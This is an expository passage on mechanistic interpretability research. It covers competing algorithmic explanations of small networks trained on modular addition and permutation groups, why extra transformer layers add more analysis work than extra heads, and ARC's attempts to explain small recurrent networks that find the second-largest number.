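The extra factor is a weakness because different sums can share the same midpoint. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre even though the sums are 8 and 10. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles that fail on different pairs. Zhong and colleagues found that one such network was 32.8 percent accurate when restricted to a single circle and 91.4 percent accurate with three. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

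Networks with strong attention mostly learned the Clock algorithm, while those with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Attention strength, a design choice unrelated to addition, therefore changed which algorithm the networks learned, although every network compared reached perfect validation accuracy.

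Many networks matched neither description. Among the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34 percent passed the researchers' test for arranging the numbers in circles. For those with two, three and four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 percent. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. The test was strict and may have rejected some networks that do use circles, because the analysis it relies on can fail to separate two circles of similar size. Even so, a large share of the networks that solved the field's favourite clean task had no ready explanation.

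In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. They argue that Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which certain sets of remainders identify a single number within a range. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a trained network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, such as 17 and its neighbours 9 and 25 on the circle for frequency 14, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to win by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed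 this pattern.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They grouped the neurons by frequency and found that the inputs to each group, taken as a whole, formed the flat disc expected from the Pizza in both fixed-attention and normal-attention networks. This held for hundreds of newly trained networks and for the original Clock network, which they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' code repository. The only design that gave a different shape kept the two numbers' codes separate instead of adding them. Its inputs formed a torus (the surface of a ring), and the disc is a flattened projection of that torus.

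Whether this settles the matter depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues point out that two programs can both do a breadth-first search while storing their data differently. But the original Clock and Pizza networks differ measurably in how much their confidence depends on the distance between the inputs, and an analyst needs to know that to predict which sums a network is most likely to get wrong. The two are probably ends of a range. For someone estimating how hard a network will be to explain, it is more worrying that researchers took over two years to find out that the well-known Clock network resembles a Pizza network internally.

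### Three explanations of the same networks

A permutation is a reordering of objects, such as a shuffle of cards. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single one of the 120. A network can learn to identify that single shuffle from the two, just as it can learn to add. Mathematicians call a set of operations a group if they combine in this way and each one can be reversed. Numbers under modular addition also form a group, but order matters only for the shuffles.

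*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve every such task with a generalized version of the circle algorithm. Every group has a limited set of irreducible representations, which are basic ways of assigning a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For modular addition, most of these matrices are rotations. For shuffles of five cards, one representation assigns 1 to shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number, and another uses 4 by 4 matrices. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that reverses a candidate answer c, and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c is correct.

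The evidence was much like that for modular addition. Two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the main network's scores. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the product matrices almost exactly from the neurons' activity. When they removed the 4 by 4 product from that activity, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found the same pattern in seven groups. One result fitted less well, because only about 11 percent of the variance in the neurons for the 4 by 4 matrices corresponded to the product. Most of the rest came from the two inputs separately.

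In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of 1 and −1. They concluded that most neurons check for a simple property of the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to position 5. The combined shuffle has the property exactly when those two positions are the same. A neuron can check this by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, so that the two values add up to zero only when the positions match. There are 25 such properties, and together they identify the shuffle.

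All the shuffles that share one of these properties form a coset. Stander and colleagues tested every neuron in 228 networks against every subgroup of the shuffles. Over 99 percent of the neurons were more uniform within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost perfectly uniform within them. Their account also predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help the network, even though it wasn't trained that way, because ReLU discards negative sums. The replacement reduced the average loss from about two millionths to less than one trillionth.

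Stander and colleagues also explained why the matrix explanation had seemed to fit. The number of cosets containing both the right answer and a candidate c rises and falls with the diagonal total that Chughtai and colleagues had calculated, so the scores look similar under both explanations.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had found something true about single neurons but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Shuffles of four cards are easier to picture than shuffles of five, because each one corresponds to a rotation or reflection that maps a tetrahedron onto itself. This movement can be written as a matrix, and it also rearranges the four corners. A neuron whose weights come from one corner therefore belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found.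 It also has the same value for all movements that take this corner to the same place, and those movements form a coset. For five cards, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions in the same way, with at least one neuron for every pair of points.

This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues had seen networks learn one representation for five cards far more often than another, even though both use 4 by 4 matrices. The smallest set of points for the more common one has 5 members, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

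Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into proofs about accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. If a network follows their description exactly, its margin is the same for every pair of shuffles, so one run is enough to check all 14,400 pairs. The proof bounds how far the real network differs from this ideal one. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. For about half of the networks, the guarantee was zero. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks departed from the description, for example by leaving out some of the pairs of points. Proofs built on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network.

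A failed proof doesn't refute the coset account, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions in translating it may have been needlessly pessimistic. They got a more damaging result when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not fit. The results went in the same direction as before, so the original results are only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have counted against it.

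All three teams studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on a task with a complete mathematical theory, and had every possible input available. The first two described their accounts as complete, while the third claimed to understand only about half of the networks it examined. Analysts of messier networks will probably make such mistakes more often and notice them less often.

Theorists have since confirmed what the three accounts agree on. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (and its mirror image, where the two differ). The proof covers networks that see the whole table of combinations and whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. For groups in which order doesn't matter,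 such as modular addition, the paper also shows how the neurons combine to give the right answer. At least in this setting, then, a group's mathematics predicts what the individual neurons look like. The dispute over shuffles was mostly about how the neurons fit together.

### When there is no compact rule to find

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published a small transformer trained to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes, and challenged others to recover the undisclosed rule behind the labels. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn argued that the network had not learned the rule. If they are right, nobody could have recovered it from the weights alone. Explanations of such a network are also hard to grade, because a correct account of its computation would differ from the answer that the challenge asks for.

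Other tasks have no rule to learn. An athlete's sport can't be inferred from their name, so a network has to store each case. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how a language model does this. They traced the lookup to a group of early MLP layers but could not explain it neuron by neuron. They suspected that the task itself makes this difficult. A network that learns to add can reuse the same meaningful intermediate steps for every sum, but shared steps don't help with memorizing unrelated facts, so the steps between the name and the sport may have no meaning. The best available explanation may then be a lookup table as long as the list of facts.

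*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models it examined rely on a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic, even though ordinary arithmetic has a short rule and language models have seen huge numbers of examples of it. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, such as an answer within a certain range or an input with a certain remainder, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. For 47 + 25, one neuron might favour answers between 60 and 80 and another might favour answers that end in 2. No single neuron does the addition, but with enough of them, 72 usually gets the highest score.

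The modular addition network also combines partial rules, since each frequency only narrows the answer down and the network needs several of them. But these rules all have the same form, so one formula with five frequencies filled in describes them all. A bag of heuristics contains several kinds of rules with irregular boundaries, so an analyst has to list them.

Newer studies find more order in language models' arithmetic, though they don't agree on how much. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size, and argues that the models add with a version of the Clock. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that a model from Anthropic has one pathway that estimates the size of a sum and another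 that computes its last digit. These findings may conflict less than their titles suggest, because a model can represent numbers in an orderly way and still process them messily afterwards. The shuffling dispute is a reason to treat all of them as provisional.

### The task or the solution?

The network that Nanda and colleagues explained learned an unreadable solution before a readable one. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorized the pairs it saw. The circle algorithm developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still did badly on new pairs. By about 14,000 passes, the memorized solution had largely gone and performance on new pairs had jumped, a delayed improvement called grokking. The network never made this jump when Nanda and colleagues trained it without weight decay or a similar pressure. Weight decay constantly pulls the weights towards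 zero, which favours solutions that need less total weight. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats memorizing and trigonometric circuits as competing within one network, and hypothesizes that no other kind of circuit matters much for the loss on this task.

An analyst who received the network after 1,000 training passes would have had the same task, design and number of weights, but no circle algorithm to find. The task's structure therefore affects readability only indirectly, by determining whether a compact solution exists. The network's design and training determine whether it reaches that solution. An analyst can predict from the task alone that a network will be hard to reverse-engineer if no compact solution exists, as with unrelated facts, but can predict much less from the task if one does.

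The structure of the learned solution is a better predictor, but using it is nearly circular, because we usually have to read a solution to find out whether it is readable. A sign that is easy to check beforehand would help. Accuracy on new inputs is one, because a network that has only memorized will fail on them. But high accuracy doesn't rule out much else, since the transformers that matched neither the Clock nor the Pizza also had perfect validation accuracy.

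A more informative sign is whether the weights become simple when rewritten in the right terms. In the modular addition network, the weights' concentration on a few frequencies rose sharply as the memorized solution disappeared, and a computer can measure this without anyone understanding the algorithm. But someone has to know that frequencies are the right terms. For shuffles of five cards, Stander and colleagues could try all 156 subgroups on each neuron because mathematicians had already listed them. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers can be defined in one line but has no such list, which may be partly why ARC's network for this task is still unexplained.

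To measure how much the task affects readability, researchers would have to change only the task and keep the design and training fixed. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) has a suitable set of tasks. Its networks learn four rules for combining two shuffles, a and b: the ordinary product ab, aba⁻¹, a⁻¹b⁻¹ab and ab²a⁻¹, where a⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes a. All four have the same inputs, possible answers and underlying group, so if analysts could explain far more of the networks for one rule than for another, the difference would have to come from the rule.

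## Why do extra layers cost more than extra heads?

Extra layers make a transformer harder to analyze than extra attention heads do, mainly because heads in the same layer work in parallel, while a new layer works on everything the earlier layers have written. An extra head in an existing layer is one more component to analyze, but a new layer also gives every earlier head new ways to affect the answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) works out this difference for attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers, and leaves out normalization.

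### Where to look and what to copy

A head's calculation has two separate parts. One determines where the head looks and the other determines what it copies from there. If x_i is the residual stream at position i, the head's attention score from position i to position j is

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights A(i, j). The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

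output(i) = sum over j of A(i, j) W_OV x_j

where W_OV combines the head's value matrix with the matrix that writes the result back into the stream. Elhage and colleagues call the part that sets the attention weights the QK circuit and the part that does the copying the OV circuit. In the largest-of-four network, the QK circuit is the rising curve and the OV circuit is the table that raises the score of the number attended to.

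The split helps because softmax is the only step in a head that isn't multiplication and addition. An analyst can run the model once, record the attention weights, and treat them as fixed. Everything else the heads do is then linear, so the analyst can multiply the matrices out.

In a one-layer language model, this reduces each head to two tables whose rows and columns are tokens (words or pieces of words). One table gives the attention score between any two tokens, and the other gives how much attending to a token changes the score of each next token. Together they describe rules about three tokens, such as "if the text contained 'keep' and the current word is 'in', raise the score of 'mind'". With about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. That is too many for anyone to read, but each entry has a known meaning, and Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to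 knowing how to query a large database.

The tables also explain some odd mistakes. If a head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it copies depends only on "keep", not on the current word.

### Heads add, layers multiply

All the heads in a layer read the same stream and add their results to it. With attention weights fixed, a one-layer model with h heads is therefore a sum of 1 + h terms, one for each head and one for the direct path, which carries a token's code straight to the output. An analyst can study each term separately.

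A second layer reads the whole sum that the first layer produced. Suppose each layer has two heads, a₁ and a₂ in the first and b₁ and b₂ in the second, and let 1 stand for skipping a layer. Leaving out the matrices at the two ends, the model computes

(1 + b₁ + b₂)(1 + a₁ + a₂) = 1 + a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ + b₁a₁ + b₁a₂ + b₂a₁ + b₂a₂

Each of the nine terms is a path from input to output that goes through at most one head per layer. With h heads per layer, every additional layer multiplies the number of paths by 1 + h, so a model with L layers has (1 + h)^L paths. The same 144 heads can give very different totals:

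| Layers | Heads per layer | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 145 |
| 2 | 72 | 5,329 |
| 4 | 36 | 1,874,161 |
| 12 | 12 | about 2.3 × 10^13 |

*Paths through attention-only models with fixed attention weights, worked out from the formula.*

The last row has the same arrangement of heads as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, although GPT-2 also has MLP layers. Adding 12 heads as a thirteenth layer multiplies the number of paths by 13. Adding one head to each existing layer instead multiplies it by only 2.4, and adding all 12 to one existing layer nearly doubles it.

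### How later heads use earlier ones

An earlier head can change a later head's values, its keys or its queries. Elhage and colleagues call these V-, K- and Q-composition.

In V-composition, the later head copies information the earlier head has already copied. If both heads attend to the previous position, together they move information two positions forward. Such a pair behaves like one additional head with its own attention pattern. These pairs are the products, such as b₁a₁, in the expansion above.

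K-composition changes what a later head can find at a position. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, an induction head predicts "Potter" the next time it gets to "Harry". This takes two layers:

1. At "Potter", a first-layer head attends to the previous position and records in the stream that the token before this one was "Harry".
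2. At the second "Harry", a second-layer head's query matches keys at positions that come after a "Harry", so the head attends to "Potter".
3. The second-layer head raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this, because its attention scores depend only on the two tokens and their positions, and nothing in the stream at "Potter" shows which token came before. To test their account, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually follow each other wouldn't help. The induction heads still found the right positions.

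Q-composition changes the later head's query. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). The heads that turn "small" into "large" attend to "petit" partly because the stream at the final position already contains a signal for "opposite". The final token is only a quotation mark, so earlier attention must have brought that signal there. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this signal in the queries, the model began to predict synonyms of "small".

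An analyst who examined only an induction head would see it attend to "Potter" and copy it, but wouldn't learn why it attended there. Even Elhage and colleagues, who knew what to look for, initially missed some of the composition in their two-layer model because of a software bug. Their diagram showed the induction heads reading from a single first-layer head, but the corrected version showed that two of them also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

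The path count leaves all of this out because it treats attention weights as fixed. It counts an induction head as one path through one second-layer head, and that path doesn't include the first-layer head that the induction head depends on. Explaining the attention weights requires a second count. With h heads per layer, the stream that a second-layer head reads is a sum of 1 + h pieces. The attention score multiplies the pieces at one position by the pieces at another, which gives (1 + h)² terms. In the model with two layers of 72 heads, that is 5,329 terms for each second-layer head. In the model with twelve layers of 12 heads, a single head in the last layer has about 3.2 × 10^24 terms, even if all earlier attention weights are fixed. The number of terms needed to explain where a deep head attends therefore grows even faster with depth than the number of paths needed to explain what the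 heads copy.

### Most paths hardly matter

These totals greatly overstate the work, because a trained network makes little use of most paths. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) used the same expansion in *Attention is not all you need* and counted paths by length. The number of paths that pass through exactly l heads is the number of ways to choose l of the L layers, multiplied by h^l. With 12 layers of 12 heads each, about 94 percent of paths pass through ten or more heads, and only 9,649 pass through two or fewer.

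Dong and colleagues proved that long paths tend to lose information. Each head averages over positions, which makes the vectors at different positions more alike. The next head's attention is then more even, so it blends the vectors further. After a few layers, a path adds nearly the same vector at every position. The proof requires fairly small weights, but the effect was also common in experiments outside that range. Dong and colleagues concluded that attention networks behave like a collection of shallow networks, because the stream can carry information past a layer unchanged.

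Many tiny contributions could still add up, so Elhage and colleagues measured the combined effect of all the V-composition in their two-layer model. They fixed the attention weights, simultaneously removed every path that passes through two heads, and found that the model's predictions got only slightly worse. They expected such paths to matter more in larger models. The measurement doesn't cover K- and Q-composition, which the model's induction heads depend on.

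Even if only a few paths matter, the analyst has to find them. Kamath and colleagues faced this problem when they traced how one feature influenced another in a later layer. (A feature is a direction in the stream that represents a recognizable property, such as "this is a name".) The number of possible routes through the heads grew exponentially with the number of layers in between. They avoided the problem by describing the stream in terms of features at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer and passes through at most one head. The tradeoff was that the links through MLP layers might hold only for the prompt they were studying.

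MLP layers don't expand into paths because they are nonlinear. ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero, so applying it to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each term and then adding. If one head contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −5, the neuron outputs 0, but processing the contributions separately and adding the results would give 3. The output therefore can't be divided into a part from each head. MLP layers contain about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Olah describes attention-only transformers as a special case in which analysts can avoid interpreting the intermediate activations. In an ordinary transformer, analysts have to describe those activations, and errors in their descriptions can compound from layer to layer.

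### Unused depth

A network with many layers also may not carry out many steps. In an informal experiment, a researcher tried to get eight-layer transformers with six heads per layer to compute one step per layer. The first task involved chains of plus and minus signs, and the networks instead learned to count the minus signs, which needs only one layer.

The researcher then switched to combining chains of six symmetries of an equilateral triangle (the rotations and reflections that map it onto itself), where order matters and counting doesn't help. The triangle has six symmetries, so a network can either apply a 36-entry table once per step or memorize the answers to all 46,656 possible chains. Ordinary transformers always memorized the answers when trained, like language models, to predict every token in the sequence. They sometimes learned to work step by step when the researcher gave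 long chains more weight and initially trained them only on the final answer, but this depended on the random starting weights.

In one successful network, most of the intermediate results appeared one after another, from the lower layers to the higher ones. The exception was the fifth step, where the network seemed to use a combined table. Erasing each intermediate result at the layer where the next step needed it ruined the network's accuracy, but the same intervention did not ruin the accuracy of a network that had memorized the chains.

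Depth doesn't always make an explanation longer. The network that used more of its layers has the shorter explanation, because a table of 36 entries applied repeatedly is much easier to state than one with 46,656 entries. The difficulty comes from discovering which components feed which others, and the number of layers only limits how complicated those connections can get.

### When several heads share a job

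Extra heads add little work when the analyst can read them one at a time, which requires each head to do a recognizable job by itself. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), researchers trained small one-layer transformers on sequences with more three-token rules than the model had heads. They chose rules like those for "keep", in which the right continuation depends on the current word, so that one head couldn't follow several without mistakes. The models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head superposition, by analogy with the way networks store more features than they have dimensions.

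Two heads can handle three such rules, as in this made-up example. When head 1 attends to "keep", it adds 2 to the score of "mind", −2 to "bay" and 1.5 to "wraps". Head 2 adds −2, 2 and 1.5 to the same three scores.

| Current word | Heads attending to "keep" | Score of "mind" | Score of "bay" | Score of "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | Head 1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| at | Head 2 | −2 | 2 | 1.5 |
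| under | Both | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The highest-scoring prediction is correct every time, but neither head has a function that an analyst could name. Head 1 appears to predict "mind" and, for no obvious reason, "wraps". The analyst can see the rule for "keep under wraps" only by adding the two heads' outputs.

A later toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) packed five attention functions into two heads, but mostly only when each function copied a small part of the stream, so the result may depend on the kind of task. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up to the 2023 work, raised the more basic objection that analysts who expect three-token rules may see superposition when the model is running an algorithm they haven't understood.

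Real language models spread functions over heads, though estimates of how often depend on the method. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer of two language models. Each replacement has thousands of small heads that can write in only one direction each, and only a few are active at a time. About a quarter of the small heads drew on several of the original heads. The small heads are often easy to describe. For "36+62=", one moves the first number forward if it is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8; only 36 meets all three conditions.

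In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether one head per function is enough. They approximated the attention layers of an 18-layer model using 100,000 features, each of which could use any mixture of a layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to get the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. Describing two layers together took about half as many active features as describing them separately, a sign that some functions are spread across layers. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that studying one head at a time makes a model look more complicated than it is.

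The clearest individual case comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), in which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues divided the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any given input. In the attention layer they examined most closely, every query and key piece extended over more than one head. One head in that layer looks like a "previous-token head", since it gives about 60 percent of its attention to the token just before. But when they removed a single query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. The heads seemed to read mostly different information from those tokens, so they probably weren't just backups for one another. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the term "attention head superposition" for this because a function can be spread over several heads even if the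 layer has no more functions than heads.

Counting paths understates how much work extra heads add, because several heads can share a function. Twelve heads contribute only 12 terms to the sum, but they form 4,095 possible groups, any of which might carry out a function together. The new methods avoid searching through these groups by learning units that can draw on any mixture of heads, which is possible because the model adds the heads' outputs together.

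Researchers have made less progress on why heads attend where they do, which Jermyn et al. considered the main unsolved problem. He et al. found many units that matched known kinds of head, but their early attempts to find pairs linked by K- or Q-composition failed. Kamath et al. did better by breaking each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. Their method showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" after "Aunt" in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally". Earlier heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and later heads attend to names marked this way. To confirm this, they had to change between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads, partly, they suspect, because other heads compensate when some stop attending. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head did not attend to other positions.

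Other methods look for the small part of the residual stream that explains a head's attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify the signals that make a head attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the query-key space into a few interpretable parts.

None of these studies varied only the number of heads and measured how much longer the analysis took. Such an experiment would need care because designers usually divide a fixed width among the heads, so a model with more heads also has smaller ones. Zhong and colleagues found that modular addition networks with several layers matched the known circular solution much less often than those with one. This hints that extra layers make analysis harder, but it doesn't show how long an analyst would need to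 explain the networks that didn't match.

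## How fast does difficulty rise as a small network grows?

Difficulty can rise very fast. ARC's AlgZoo collection includes a family of networks that learned the same simple task. ARC has explained one with 10 weights completely, one with 32 weights more or less, and one with 432 weights only in part. But the number of weights can't be the whole reason, because ARC's researchers have since predicted the average outputs of untrained networks with over 300,000 weights using less computation than running them would take.

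The AlgZoo networks in this family find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. For a sequence x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, a network with d neurons computes

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

scores = W_oh hₙ

Here h, a list of d numbers, is the network's memory. W_hi brings in the new number, W_hh updates the memory, and W_oh turns the final memory into one score per position. For the sequence 4, 6, 9, 5, 3, the second position should get the highest score. The actual inputs come from a normal distribution, so about half of them are negative. Each step works on the result of the previous step, so a longer sequence makes the network deeper, just as extra layers do.

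| Neurons (d) | Sequence length (n) | Weights | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | In part |

*The three networks that ARC describes in detail. The number of weights is d(1 + d + n).*

### Ten weights and forty bits

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the smallest network only has to compare its inputs. ARC built a perfect version by hand in which one neuron ends at max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the other at max(0, x₀ − x₁). On the input 3, 5 the neurons end at 2 and 0, so the network picks the first position, which holds the 3.

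The weights of the trained network have the same signs but less exact values. Once an analyst knows which neurons are active and which ones ReLU has set to zero, the rest is multiplication and addition. The second position's lead over the first is then

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever x₀ is larger and negative whenever x₁ is larger.

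There are six cases, because the first number can be positive or negative and, at the second step, one neuron, the other, or both can be active. The four cases with one active neuron never include a tie, so ARC only had to check which of the two coefficients is larger. Near-ties fall in the two cases where both neurons are active, and there the network works only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal. Training had made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated that the network should fail on about one input in 13,000 (2π × 2,048), which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while random testing would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

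The same steps give the total for surprise accounting:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four entries of W_hh is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy cases
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of optimization, since training probably had to push the coefficients together. ARC therefore fully understands this network by its own criterion.

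### Why checking every case stops working

ARC describes this analysis as fairly brute force because it goes through the network's linear regions one by one. A linear region is a set of inputs for which the same neurons are active at every step. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-weight network, each of 16 neurons can be active or inactive at each of ten steps, so there are up to 2^160 combinations. Most of these can't occur (in the smallest network, only 6 of 16 combinations do), but ARC considers brute force hopeless at this size.

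Even a complete list of regions wouldn't count as an explanation. If each weight takes 32 bits to store, the 432 weights hold 13,824 bits, and training can't have applied more optimization than that. An analysis with just one bit of surprise per region exceeds this limit at the 13,825th region. Checking that many regions would also take longer than estimating the accuracy from random inputs.

ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for the 32-weight network. In the hand-built network for two numbers, the symmetry is exact. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the two scores, so any check on positive first numbers also covers negative ones. In a trained network the two halves match only roughly, and the analyst has to work out how much the mismatch matters. ARC produced two estimates of the 32-weight network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts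 of computation. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but its researchers learned enough from the analysis to build a better one by hand, with 99.99 percent accuracy.

### Running maxima

For the 432-weight network, ARC looked instead for neurons whose values have a simple meaning. Five of the 16 neurons have few strong connections to the rest, and ARC could work out what they do by rounding their weights to 0, 1 or −1.

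Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. When a new number arrives, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' old values, which is the old record. Neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number beats that record, or zero if it doesn't. Three more neurons build on these two:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
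| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

*Neuron values after each number in the sequence 4, 6, 9, 5, 3, worked out from ARC's rounded weights.*

Neuron 7 holds the amount by which the newest number falls short of the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the newest, so after t numbers its value is approximately

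max(0, x₀, …, xₜ₋₃, xₜ₋₁) − xₜ₋₁

Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that one. ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. They are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. In the last row, we can tell from neuron 7 that the largest number is 3 + 6 = 9, and from neuron 1 that the largest without the third number from the end is 3 + 3 = 6. So the third number from the end must be the 9, and the second-largest number is 6.

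ARC's hand-built network with 99 percent accuracy extends this idea to all ten leave-one-out maxima. It needs 22 neurons, but the trained network has only 16 and so probably takes shortcuts. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to hand-built ones.

The unexplained part matters a great deal for predicting accuracy. Using the hand-built network's 99 percent as an estimate for the trained network would give an error of 3.7 percentage points. Running the trained network on 33 random inputs typically gives an estimate that close. Running it on 10,000 reduces the typical error to 0.2 points and takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. A small network is easy to sample as well as inspect, so a mechanistic estimate has to be very good to compete with sampling.

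ARC has made this an open challenge. A method has to match the squared error of sampling when both use the same amount of computation, with the error averaged over noisy copies of the network. ARC expects that a solution would have to combine the analysis of individual neurons with the symmetry-based checking that worked for the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of this work. ARC would consider a solution a major research breakthrough.

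### What readers found

Several readers of ARC's post attempted the challenge, and one found a simple formula for the input that four of the neurons receive from the rest of the network. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared, and it accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation in that input. But the reader had fitted the formula to the network's activity and only partly understood how the weights produce it. The reader also hadn't studied most of the other neurons and didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

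Keane went further and sorted the neurons into groups by their behaviour and connections. Some, which Keane calls comparators, compare new numbers with earlier ones. The network's memory moves along a spiral with each step, so its angle shows how long ago a number arrived. The same spiral encodes the position of the second-largest number whether it comes before or after the largest, and a smaller correction distinguishes the two cases. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

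Keane also noticed that the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable after a large number arrives. An analyst who knows the pattern can combine all the remaining steps into a single matrix. This matrix is different for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. There are 90 such pairs, far fewer than the number of linear regions.

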